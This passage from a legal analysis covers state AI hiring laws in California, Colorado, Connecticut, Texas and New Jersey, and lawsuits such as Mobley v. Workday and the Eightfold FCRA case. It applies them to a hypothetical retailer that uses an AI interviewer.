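SB 947 also shifts the burden of proof to the employer once someone shows that it used an automated system in a disciplinary decision. The employer must then prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This does not help an applicant who wants to show how much her interview score counted, because the duties on human review and notice cover only discipline and dismissal. SB 947 omits the notice to job applicants that SB 7 would have required.

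One provision of SB 947 might still apply to hiring. It prohibits employers from using an automated system to violate employment or civil rights laws, and it does not mention employees. If courts apply it to job applicants, an employer whose AI interviewer discriminated could owe a penalty of $500 per violation on top of whatever it owed under the Fair Employment and Housing Act.

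## Colorado: from a duty to prevent discrimination to notice and human review

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI, but it repealed the law two years later, before it took effect. The replacement starts on January 1, 2027, the same day as California's ADMT duties. It requires the retailer to tell applicants to its Denver store that it uses the software, explain each rejection and, within limits, have a person reconsider the decision on request. It does not require employers to look for bias in their software.

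### The law that never took effect

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. It covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and other important matters. It required vendors and employers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact. The retailer would have needed a risk-management program and a yearly impact assessment of its interviews. If the assessment had revealed the women's impact ratio of 0.67, the retailer would have had to respond or show that doing nothing was reasonable.

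Polis had doubts about the law when he signed it, and in August 2025 the legislature delayed its start from February to June 30, 2026. In April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to stop it. According to the National Law Review, xAI and the attorney general jointly asked the federal court to suspend enforcement, and the court agreed on April 27. On May 14, Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced the law. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* lists the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the risk-management programs among the parts the legislature dropped.

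Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the lawsuit was still pending in early October and that enforcement was suspended. The suspension probably won't help an employer in January, because the court issued its order before the new act existed, in a case about duties that the legislature has since repealed. According to the National Law Review, many of xAI's claims are moot. xAI could still challenge the new act, or the parties could agree on another pause.

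Davis Polk writes that the act takes effect on January 1 provided the attorney general finishes his rules by then. The signed text requires him to adopt rules by that date but doesn't make the act's start date depend on them. The retailer should therefore prepare for January 1 whatever happens to the rules.

### When a score "materially influences" a decision

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines ADMT as technology that processes personal data and generates output, such as a score or ranking, that someone uses "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person. Connect Talent easily meets this definition. The act excludes tools that only summarize, organize or present information for a person to review, so an employer that used the software only for transcripts would not be covered, as would also be true in New York. A general-purpose chatbot can also be exempt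 if nobody markets it for such decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. That exemption doesn't apply to Connect Talent because AWS sells it for hiring.

The act's duties begin when the output "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a *de minimis* (trivial) factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or by narrowing the choice. In Denver, the retailer rejects 800 of its thousand applicants because of their scores, so the scores clearly meet this test. Colorado's act may apply even if a person makes every decision, whereas California exempts an employer whose reviewer takes a real part in the decision.

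The act protects any job applicant who lives in Colorado and anyone whom a company doing business there considers for an opportunity in the state. A Wyoming resident who applies to the retailer's Denver store is therefore protected, whereas New York's notice goes only to city residents. A Denver resident who applies to the retailer's Chicago store may be protected too, since the text doesn't say that a Colorado resident's job must be in Colorado. The act excludes work that cannot lead to an employer-employee relationship, such as freelance contracts. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that Colorado has no minimum company size and includes nonprofits, so a family-owned shop that California's privacy rules don't cover would have to comply.

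The definition of *de minimis* matters most to employers that combine the score with other criteria. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked the public to choose between two tests. Under the first, only a factor with a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" effect would be *de minimis*. Under the second, a factor could be *de minimis* if other information independent of the software played a significantly larger role. In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, Fisher Phillips expected the choice to determine whether some of the most common recruiting tools fall under the law. The department chose the second test in a revised draft on October 6.

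If the retailer gave the interview, shop experience and weekend availability a third of the weight each, it would be exempt from New York's audit. The first test would clearly cover this arrangement. Under the second, the retailer could argue that it isn't covered because the other two criteria together count twice as much as the score. The department doesn't seem to have intended such an exemption, because the August draft's example of what an employer must explain to a rejected candidate involves a score with the same weight as human interviewers' scores.

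The drafts would also have the department presume material influence if a score concerns the applicant, the decision-maker sees it or uses it to screen what she sees, and the outcome matches it. A low score followed by a rejection meets all three conditions. Under the second test, the employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that someone with the necessary knowledge and authority independently reviewed substantial other information. A recruiter who reads every transcript and forms her own view might therefore take the retailer's decisions outside the act, much as she would in California. Nobody reads the transcripts of the 800, so the retailer cannot rebut the presumption for them.

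One change in the October draft could create a loophole. According to Crenshaw's (2026) *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, the draft lets employers rebut the presumption by pointing to consistently applied hard cut-offs. The August version concerned *other* decisive factors, such as a minimum grade average. A cut-off on the software's own score is different because the software still determines who falls below it. If the final wording is loose, though, an employer like the retailer will be tempted to claim that the decision came from its cut-off rather than the AI.

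### What the Denver applicant receives

Suppose a man applies to the Denver store in January and scores too low to reach the recruiter. Before the retailer uses his score in its decision, it has to give him a clear and conspicuous notice that it uses ADMT, with instructions for getting more information. A prominent link near the start of the interview is enough. Colorado has no waiting period like New York's and doesn't require his consent. The act applies to decisions made on or after January 1, so it also covers someone who interviews this month and is rejected in the new year.

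Within 30 days of rejecting the applicant, the retailer must give him a more useful document, describing in plain language what it decided and what role the software played. It must also tell him about his rights and give him a simple way to find out the kinds and sources of data the software used, along with the software's name, version and developer, which in this case is AWS.

The act does not explicitly require the retailer to give its reasons. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require it to do so and would rule out vague reasons such as "internal standards". The employer would have to disclose the score if it was a principal reason, disclose any factor that led to automatic denial, and describe what human reviewers did. The retailer would presumably have to write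 that he scored 61, that it considered only the 200 highest-scoring applicants, and that no employee looked at his interview. An employer that cannot explain how the software influenced the decision would break the rule, so the retailer would depend on the reasons AWS attaches to each score.

He would learn more from such a letter than any other American law covered so far guarantees, but he wouldn't learn how other applicants did. A woman with the same score would learn that she missed the cut-off, but not that women in Denver reached the shortlist at two thirds the rate of men. The 2024 act would have required an assessment of the risk of such a disparity, while the new one lets employers decide whether to check.

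The retailer will need many of these letters. If it hires 50 people from its shortlist, it rejects 150 others whom the recruiter considered. These applicants had high scores, so rejecting them doesn't match the software's output, and the presumption may not apply. But if the recruiter compared their scores when choosing whom to hire, the scores may still have materially influenced her. Sending all 950 unsuccessful applicants an explanation would be safer than trying to reconstruct how she made each choice.

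### Correcting the transcript and asking for a person

The applicant can ask how to obtain the personal data behind the decision and correct factual errors in it, but he cannot demand a correction of "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If the software transcribed "stayed late" as "came late", he can have the transcript corrected, but the act gives him no right to have the low score corrected.

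The August draft would partly close this gap. After a correction, he could ask for reconsideration, and the retailer would have to repeat the decision-making process with the correct data and send him the result. If AWS would not rescore the interview, the retailer could follow one of the draft's housing examples, in which a company that can't fix its software must have a person examine the evidence afresh.

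He can also ask for "meaningful human review" without having found an error. The act requires the reviewer to be trained and to have authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence, which for an interview is presumably the recording or transcript, and must not "default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's limitations and the main factors behind it. This standard is stronger than California's, which has no rule against defaulting to the score. But it applies only after someone has been rejected and complained, while California's applies before the decision.

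The draft adds protections for the reviewer's independence. Where feasible, the reviewer should be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Upper management may not steer the outcome, and the employer must protect the reviewer from retaliation. The reviewer may not use ADMT, so the retailer couldn't have a second AI reread the transcript. The reviewer must also give reasons specific to the applicant's evidence.

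One of the draft's examples undercuts this. A shop's software rejects a customer for a store credit card, and the reviewer confirms the rejection after checking that the software worked properly and the customer's credit score was too low, without having to examine the evidence behind that score. That may be reasonable for a fixed credit threshold, but an interview score is a judgment about how well somebody answered. A reviewer who checked only that Connect Talent had run without errors would not be reviewing that judgment, and it is hard to see how such a check would count as considering the primary evidence.

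The right to review also applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Ogletree Deakins says it is unclear what this means for high-volume hiring. If each review took half an hour, reviews for all 800 rejected applicants would take 400 hours, or ten weeks of one person's time. If only one in ten applicants asked for a review, the work would take 40 hours, or one week. To decide whether a review is reasonable, the August draft weighs its cost against the harm to the applicant, whether the harm is reversible and the size of the employer. The employer must prove that a review would be unreasonable, and a national retailer would have trouble proving that 40 hours of work is too much. The draft presumes that review is reasonable only after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing, and being turned down for a shop job probably doesn't qualify.

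Even a good review may come too late. If the retailer rejects the applicant on January 11 and he asks for a review the day he receives the explanation, the latest dates allowed are as follows.

| Step | Latest date | Source of the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer explains the rejection | February 10 | The act: 30 days after the decision |
| It confirms his request for a review | February 20 | August draft: 10 days after the request |
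| It tells him the result | March 27 | August draft: 45 days after the request |

By then, 75 days have passed since the rejection, and a store that chose an AI interviewer to hire within a day has long since filled its jobs. The August draft would require employers to put an adverse outcome on hold during the review "where possible". That makes sense for a tenant about to lose a lease. For a job applicant, it might mean keeping a position open, but the draft has no hiring example to clarify this. The hold also wouldn't start until the applicant had received the letter and asked for a review. The retailer could avoid most of the problem by sending its explanations with the rejections.

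### What the vendor has to supply

Colorado law entitles the retailer to some of the information that AWS's contract does not promise. A vendor must describe the software's intended uses, known harmful uses, known limitations and risks, and, as far as it knows, the categories of data the software was trained on. It must also provide instructions for monitoring and human review, along with the information the employer reasonably needs to write its explanations. The vendor may withhold trade secrets but must disclose that it is doing so.

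The vendor must also report material updates within a reasonable time. These include changes to the model's parameters that are likely to affect its scores in a relevant way. If AWS replaced the scoring model in November, it would have to tell a retailer in Denver, although it could do so through public release notes if it alerted each customer to them. Both companies must keep records that prove their compliance for at least three years.

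These duties apply to a vendor that markets or licenses its software to materially influence important decisions. The human review in AWS's terms is a weaker defense in Colorado than in California, because software can materially influence a decision even when a person makes it.

The act doesn't explicitly require vendors to disclose test results. A vendor would have to disclose a known risk, such as scores that put women at a disadvantage, but it has less to disclose if it has never checked. In August the department asked whether its rules should require vendors to describe their tests and results, or to admit that they had done none. It also asked how to divide the duties when a vendor runs the software for the employer, which the act doesn't directly address. AWS hosts Connect Talent, so the answer could affect who has to retrieve an applicant's recording when the applicant asks for it.

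### Who pays for discrimination

The new act dropped the duty to prevent discrimination but left Colorado's existing discrimination laws in place. The women in Denver could still sue under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, and Senate Bill 26-189 confirms that both vendors and employers may be liable. Each company is responsible for its own share of the fault. A contract that makes one company cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts is void, which undoes part of the indemnity that AWS requires from its customers.

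Both provisions have an exception that could hurt the retailer. A vendor is liable only if the employer used the software as the vendor intended, marketed or contracted for. AWS could argue in the women's lawsuit that its terms require employers to review all output before a decision, and that the retailer rejected 800 people without doing so. If a court accepted this, AWS would escape its share of the fault, and the indemnity could become enforceable again, provided AWS had given the retailer the required documentation. The retailer might answer that AWS sold it a dashboard that ranks applicants so that recruiters can work faster, and that it used the product as advertised. This is a serious argument because the act refers to marketing as well as contracts, but no court has yet considered it.

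Applicants cannot sue over a missing notice, explanation or review. Only the attorney general can enforce those duties. Violations count as deceptive trade practices, which carry penalties of up to $20,000 each under Colorado's consumer protection law. If he thinks a company can fix the problem, he must first give it 60 days to do so, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement ends in 2030. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the work in the current fiscal year, assuming the department would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. New York's experience with enforcement suggests that this will fund little of it. But a rejected applicant in Colorado who gets no explanation at least has a simple complaint to make.

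### The Chamber of Commerce, EPIC and the unfinished rules

According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, the department collected informal comments until July 13, filed its draft on August 11 and promised a revision by September 23. The revision is dated October 6, less than three weeks before the public hearing on October 26. No final version appears to have come out, and the deadline is less than four weeks away.

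Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups complained about the timetable at the hearing. In his comments for the Chamber, Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, or for staggered deadlines. The department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and he objected that this offer doesn't bind anyone. He has a point, particularly because Attorney General Phil Weiser leaves office in January and his successor will decide whom to pursue. Still, employers have known the act's main duties since May, and the uncertainty is mostly about the details.

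The Chamber's most substantial objection is to the presumption of material influence. Crenshaw writes that it treats correlation as causation. If a trained recruiter reads a weak interview and rejects the applicant for her own reasons, unaffected by the score, the presumption still applies because her decision matches the low score. He argues that this penalizes accurate software and gives employers less reason to pay for careful human review. The objection is sound for that recruiter, but she can rebut the presumption by keeping a record of her reasoning. Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to prove a recruiter's reasons while the employer held all the evidence. The objection does not help the retailer with the 800 applicants, because the score plainly caused those rejections.

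Crenshaw also opposes giving people their scores when they ask for their data. He warns that competitors or fraudsters could use the scores to work out how a model functions, and would rather have companies disclose the categories of data behind them. One applicant's score reveals very little about Connect Talent, but a few hundred applicants who shared their scores and answers online might learn which answers score well. But applicants who don't know their scores can't judge how close they came or whether a review is worth requesting. The Chamber also objects that employers would have to name every source of data, including their vendors' own sources. This matters less for an interview in which most of the data comes from the applicant.

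In September, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* argued that the definitions were broader than those in California, Connecticut and the EU's data protection law. The comparison with California is correct, but the breadth comes largely from the statute. The department can explain what "materially influence" means but can't replace the legislature's test with California's.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, wants stricter rules. In July, EPIC (2026) and two consumer organizations, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, urged the department to close loopholes in the act itself. They argued that people often can't see the risks of automated decisions because the decisions happen inside a corporate "black box". In October, EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step but warned that employers and other users of ADMT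 could exploit some of them to evade their duties. Its lawyer Kara Williams testified at the hearing that many of the draft rules would let these companies "continue to avoid responsibility" for the harm they cause.

The hiring case supports this concern. The employer holds the evidence of how much a score counted, and the test the department chose in October gives it a reason to claim that other information counted more. An applicant who receives no explanation because the employer decided that the score was *de minimis* has no way to challenge that decision and can't sue. Under the credit card example, a company could answer a request for human review without reconsidering the person's case. Stricter rules would require more staff time, as the Chamber warns, but employers would spend much of it reading interviews that AWS's terms already require them to review.

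### Connecticut, Texas and New Jersey

Connecticut's 2026 act, Senate Bill 5, resembles Colorado's. According to *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026), an employer must tell people about the automated process and its purpose. After an adverse employment decision, it must also disclose the main reasons, how much the automated output contributed, and the type and source of the data. Connecticut's statute itself requires reasons, while in Colorado that requirement depends on the attorney general's rules. But the right to examine and correct data covers only data that the person did not provide. It may not clearly cover transcription errors, since the applicant provided the answer that the software transcribed incorrectly. Mills reports that the act's first obligations began on October 1, including a duty to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs.

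Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class. Under the act, a disparate impact alone is not enough to show that intent. If the retailer used Connect Talent in Houston and women had an impact ratio of 0.67, that ratio alone would not prove a violation. The act also doesn't require private employers to notify applicants, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The women would have to rely on older employment laws, under which Texas still recognizes disparate-impact claims.

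In New Jersey, an employer can be liable for the results of an automated interview. The state's Division on Civil Rights adopted regulations in December 2025 that explain how disparate impact works under the Law Against Discrimination, including for automated hiring tools. If women in a Newark store showed that the interview put them at a disadvantage, the retailer would have to prove that the practice was necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. The women could still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative, such as a lower cut-off, would serve the same interest. The retailer could not defeat their claim just by showing that a recruiter had the final say over the shortlist.

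## Lawsuits against the makers of hiring software

Federal discrimination law covers the interviews at all the retailer's American stores, although the statutes don't mention AI. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) protects disabled people. Under these laws, an applicant can challenge a test or a scoring method as well as a biased recruiter. The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases, so the main legal challenges to AI hiring tools now come from applicants, some of whom are suing vendors instead of employers.

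### How applicants prove disparate impact

Suppose the women the New York store rejected sue under Title VII over their impact ratio of 0.67. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel that is hostile to such claims, sets out the three steps Congress wrote into the statute.

The women must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. They would point to the cut-off on the interview score. If sex made no difference, about 100 of the top 200 applicants would be women, with a standard deviation of 6.3. The actual number is 80, which is more than three standard deviations lower. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 600. Courts commonly treat two or three standard deviations as significant.

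The recruiter's final say over hiring doesn't help the retailer at this step, because the women are challenging the cut-off that kept them from reaching her. Hiring a balanced group might not help either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not excuse a test that blocked Black candidates by promoting enough of the Black candidates who passed.

The retailer must then prove that the interview is job-related and consistent with business necessity, so the lack of a validation study counts against it.

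If the retailer succeeds, the women can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. Advancing the top half of applicants would raise the ratio to 0.85, but the retailer could argue that this is not equally effective because it takes 25 more hours of reading. Replacing one question that causes much of the gap would be cheaper. But *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* notes that the retailer must have refused the alternative. That is hard to show if nobody measured the gap before the lawsuit.

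The ADEA is easier on employers. An employer can defend a practice by proving that the practice relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the employer doesn't have to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. The federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have also held that job applicants, unlike employees, can't bring disparate-impact claims under the act. A 58-year-old rejected by the Chicago store would therefore have to rely on Illinois law for such a claim, while one in Los Angeles could still try a federal claim.

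Under the ADA and California's rules, a disabled applicant may not need statistics to challenge a test that screens him out, but the employer can defend a test that is job-related and necessary for the business. The ADA also requires employers to provide reasonable accommodation during the application process, unless that would cause them undue hardship. An applicant with a severe stammer could ask for a written interview and sue if the retailer refused. He usually has to ask first, so he needs to know in advance that he will be talking to software.

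### Derek Mobley's hundred applications

The leading case concerns Workday, whose software thousands of companies use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley sued it in 2023 in federal court in San Francisco. Judge Rita Lin summarized his account in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and holds a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform, and every employer had turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. He says another was for a job whose requirements matched the work he was already doing as a contractor for the same company.

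Mobley sued the vendor, Workday, and none of the employers. He would have had little chance of proving a pattern against a hundred companies that had each rejected him once or twice. Workday replied that it only sells software and that the discrimination statutes don't cover it.

In July 2024, Lin ruled that software makers could be liable as employers' agents. Title VII, the ADEA and the ADA all define an employer to include its agents. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that, on her reading, an agent can be liable in its own right if employers have delegated one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview. Workday said that its tool merely implemented the employers' criteria. Lin answered, in a passage quoted by Seyfarth, that on Mobley's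 account the software was not applying those criteria "in a rote way" but "participating in the decision-making process". The speed and timing of the rejections supported his claim that no person had made them.

Lin rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate. At this stage, she had to assume his factual allegations were true.

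### From one applicant to 15,000

Four other applicants over 40, who also reported hundreds of rejections, joined Mobley's lawsuit. In May 2025, Lin let them invite others to join the age claim as a collective, a group lawsuit that people must opt into. One of the tools at issue, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that the applicants had too little in common because employers choose whether to switch on such features and how far to rely on them. Lin rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), reasoning that the applicants shared the central question of whether the system disadvantages people over 40.

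The standard for this ruling was low. Lin compared the applicants' allegations with each other and did not weigh them against Workday's evidence. The ruling's only direct consequence was that other applicants would receive a notice. In July 2025 she extended the collective to people screened with software from HiredScore, which Workday had bought the year before.

Workday has since challenged the claims one by one. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* sums up a March 2026 order on parts of the latest complaint as "not much, carry on". In June, Lin granted part of Workday's motion but let claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act proceed. According to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, she found a sufficient link to California because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools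 from its headquarters there. That reasoning wouldn't let the New York applicant use California law against AWS, which has its headquarters in Seattle and lists data centers for Connect Talent only in Virginia and Oregon.

Lin also ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA, although the appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have ruled otherwise. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately. Workday can still appeal it after a final judgment, and winning that appeal would end the age claim.

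More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. On November 10, Workday asked Lin to break it up and to deny a separate request for nationwide classes over race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings. Workday says that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections, and did not analyze age because the data Workday handed over doesn't include it.

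The missing ages are a serious problem for an age claim. The plaintiffs might estimate them from graduation dates, such as Mobley's in 1995, but someone would have to do this for a very large number of applications.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This makes a long string of rejections weaker evidence that the software is biased. But it doesn't show that the software is unbiased, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, with or without the feature. Finding an effect would require comparing older and younger applicants' success rates with the feature on and off.

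Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. She has decided several questions of law, including that an agent can be liable and that applicants can bring this kind of age claim. No court has found that Workday was in fact any employer's agent or that its software disadvantaged anyone.

### Whether AWS would be an agent

In one respect, Connect Talent fits Lin's reasoning better than Workday's matching tool does, because AWS's software conducts the interview as well as scoring it. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination laws, filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024. *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers* reports that the EEOC argued that a vendor may be an agent when an employer relies on the results of a selection procedure the vendor administers for it. AWS runs the interview on its own servers, and the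 retailer relies only on the interview results for 800 of the thousand New York applicants.

AWS would answer that its software never rejects anyone. Workday has already made a similar argument, telling the court that its tools don't recommend or screen out applicants. Judge Lin replied that participating in a decision covers more than automatic rejection. So at least in her court, it is not a complete defense for the vendor that the employer makes the final decision.

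AWS could argue more persuasively that the retailer approved the questions and chose the cut-off. A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by typing speed only carries out the employer's instructions, so its maker would not be considered an agent. Connect Talent, however, also chooses follow-up questions and scores each answer. The retailer approved "problem-solving" as a competency but didn't decide that a particular applicant's story deserved two points out of five.

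A company normally becomes an agent by agreeing to act for another. AWS's best argument is that, in its contract, it agreed only to supply scores for the employer to review. If the retailer rejected 800 people on the scores alone, it delegated that decision against AWS's terms. The applicants could reply that AWS advertises hiring within a day and sells a product that makes it easy to skip the review. Under Lin's reasoning, their claim would probably survive a motion to dismiss. At trial, they would need evidence of what AWS knew about how its customers used the scores.

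AWS would have a stronger case if the retailer's recruiter read every transcript and often disagreed with the scores. It might still have to defend a lawsuit, because a low score can influence even a recruiter who reads the transcript. Lin wrote that employers' differing reliance on Workday's tools didn't matter, but she was deciding whether applicants could sue together, not whether Workday was liable. Her rulings also don't bind other judges, so a court in New York could reject the agency theory.

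A case about one store that used Connect Talent would be easier to prove than Mobley's, because the same software scored all thousand applicants under one interview plan and the retailer applied one cut-off. A lawsuit on behalf of applicants to many employers would be harder. The AI writes different questions for each job, so AWS could argue that there is no common test to examine.

### Eightfold's scores as consumer reports

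On January 20, 2026, job applicants Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, which sells software for ranking candidates, on claims that do not require proof of bias. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) lists Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer among Eightfold's customers. The applicants' lawyers at the nonprofit Towards Justice argue in the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* that Eightfold broke that act and two California laws.

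The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 law, covers background checks as well as credit reports. It applies to companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people and supply it to others for uses such as hiring. Before an employer obtains a report from such a company, it must tell the applicant in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must send them a copy and a summary of their rights. The applicant can then dispute errors with the company that produced the report.

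These duties apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. They also help an applicant earlier than Colorado's new act does, because she sees the report before the employer rejects her.

The plaintiffs say that Eightfold secretly scored applicants from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success, according to Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly labeled people as a "team player" or an "introvert" before anyone had read their applications. The plaintiffs also say that Eightfold collected data from social media profiles and other online sources. "I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me," Kistler told the New York Times, in an interview quoted by the National Law Review.

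Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it works with data from candidates and its customers, according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026). In April it asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarizes its argument that the FCRA doesn't cover software that analyzes information people provide for an employer's internal use. The case is now in federal court in California, and the judge doesn't appear to have ruled on the motion.

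Much depends on whether Eightfold adds information from elsewhere to what an applicant sent the employer. If it does, it does roughly what a background-check company does. Otherwise, its product resembles a tool for reading applications.

AWS would be harder to sue over Connect Talent, because the scores come from what the applicant says in the interview and nothing AWS has published suggests that it adds outside data. But AWS does evaluate people for a fee and pass the results to employers, so a court could apply the act to AI interviewers if it decided that scoring alone was enough. Damages for a willful violation are $100 to $1,000 per applicant, or $100,000 to $1 million for a thousand New York applicants.

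### A deaf applicant's interview at Intuit

In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other lawyers filed complaints with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency against HireVue and Intuit, the maker of TurboTax. Their client, an Indigenous deaf woman identified by the initials D.K., had worked for Intuit for several tax seasons and applied for promotion to a seasonal manager's job. Intuit asked her to take a video interview on HireVue's platform. She says she requested human captioning and Intuit refused, so she had to rely on automated captions. Intuit turned her down, and she received feedback that she should practice "active listening".

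The ACLU argues that the automated speech recognition behind such interviews works worse for deaf speakers and for people who speak dialects such as Native American English. HireVue and Intuit called the complaint entirely without merit. HireVue said Intuit had not used HireVue's AI assessment for this interview, and Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. Neither agency appears to have announced a decision.

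If HireVue is right about the technology, the claim that software misjudged her speech fails. The claim about captions could survive, because an employer has to accommodate a deaf applicant whether software or a manager scores the interview. The same duty would apply to the retailer. A voice-only interview is even harder for a deaf applicant than a video interview, since she can't read lips or use sign language.

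### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In two guidance documents published in 2022 and 2023, the EEOC explained how the ADA and Title VII apply to hiring software and warned employers that they could be responsible for discrimination by a vendor's tool. The agency removed both documents from its website in January 2025, after President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, but the statutes did not change.

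Federal enforcement against AI tools had been limited before that. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the EEOC had brought no lawsuit of its own over an employer's use of AI, though it backed Mobley. In 2023 it settled a suit against the tutoring company iTutorGroup for $365,000, but that case involved a simple rule that rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older.

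In April 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the EEOC and the Justice Department then dropped the disparate-impact theory. The EEOC still handles claims of intentional discrimination, but most complaints about an AI interviewer's scores would be about discriminatory effects.

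On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel went further and told the EEOC that its rules on disparate impact were unconstitutional. It argued that fear of liability for unequal results will lead employers to make decisions by race. To prevent this, the office would treat disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Applicants would have to show early on that the practice itself caused the unequal results, and prove that an alternative would work equally well.

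Under this reading, the retailer would almost certainly win. Asking applicants for sales jobs about a difficult customer is plainly a rational way to choose among them, and the retailer wouldn't need a study showing that high scorers sell more.

The opinion is hard to reconcile with the case that started this area of law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down a company's requirement of a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. The Office of Legal Counsel now lists high-school graduation requirements and aptitude tests among the practices it presumes to be job-related. The office says *Griggs* was different because Duke Power's history of segregation created a serious risk of intentional discrimination. But the Court decided the case on the basis that the company did not intend to discriminate. Congress also amended Title VII in 1991 to put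 the burden of proving business necessity on employers, and that burden would mean little if nearly any plausible reason met it.

Still, the courts might accept the argument. The Office of Legal Counsel relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. The constitutional argument is weaker against Mobley's age claim, because the Constitution restricts the government's use of race far more than its use of age.

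The opinion also creates a problem for employers that test their software. Suppose the retailer's New York audit shows an impact ratio of 0.46 for Black applicants, and the retailer lowers the cut-off to raise the ratio. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. AWS's terms and New Jersey's rules push the retailer toward such a correction, but the federal government might treat it as a violation.

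*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) suggests how the retailer could reduce the risk. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it, and the Supreme Court ruled against the city. But the Court also said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. Rewriting the questions before next season is therefore safer than changing the cut-off after a thousand people have finished their interviews.

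The 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule are still in force. Ogletree Deakins reports that the EEOC plans to rescind them, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* says the agency has sent its proposal to the White House for review. A repeal wouldn't change Title VII or New York City's audit, which has its own formula. It could cause confusion in California, whose regulations use the federal guidelines to define adverse impact.

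### The campaign against state AI laws

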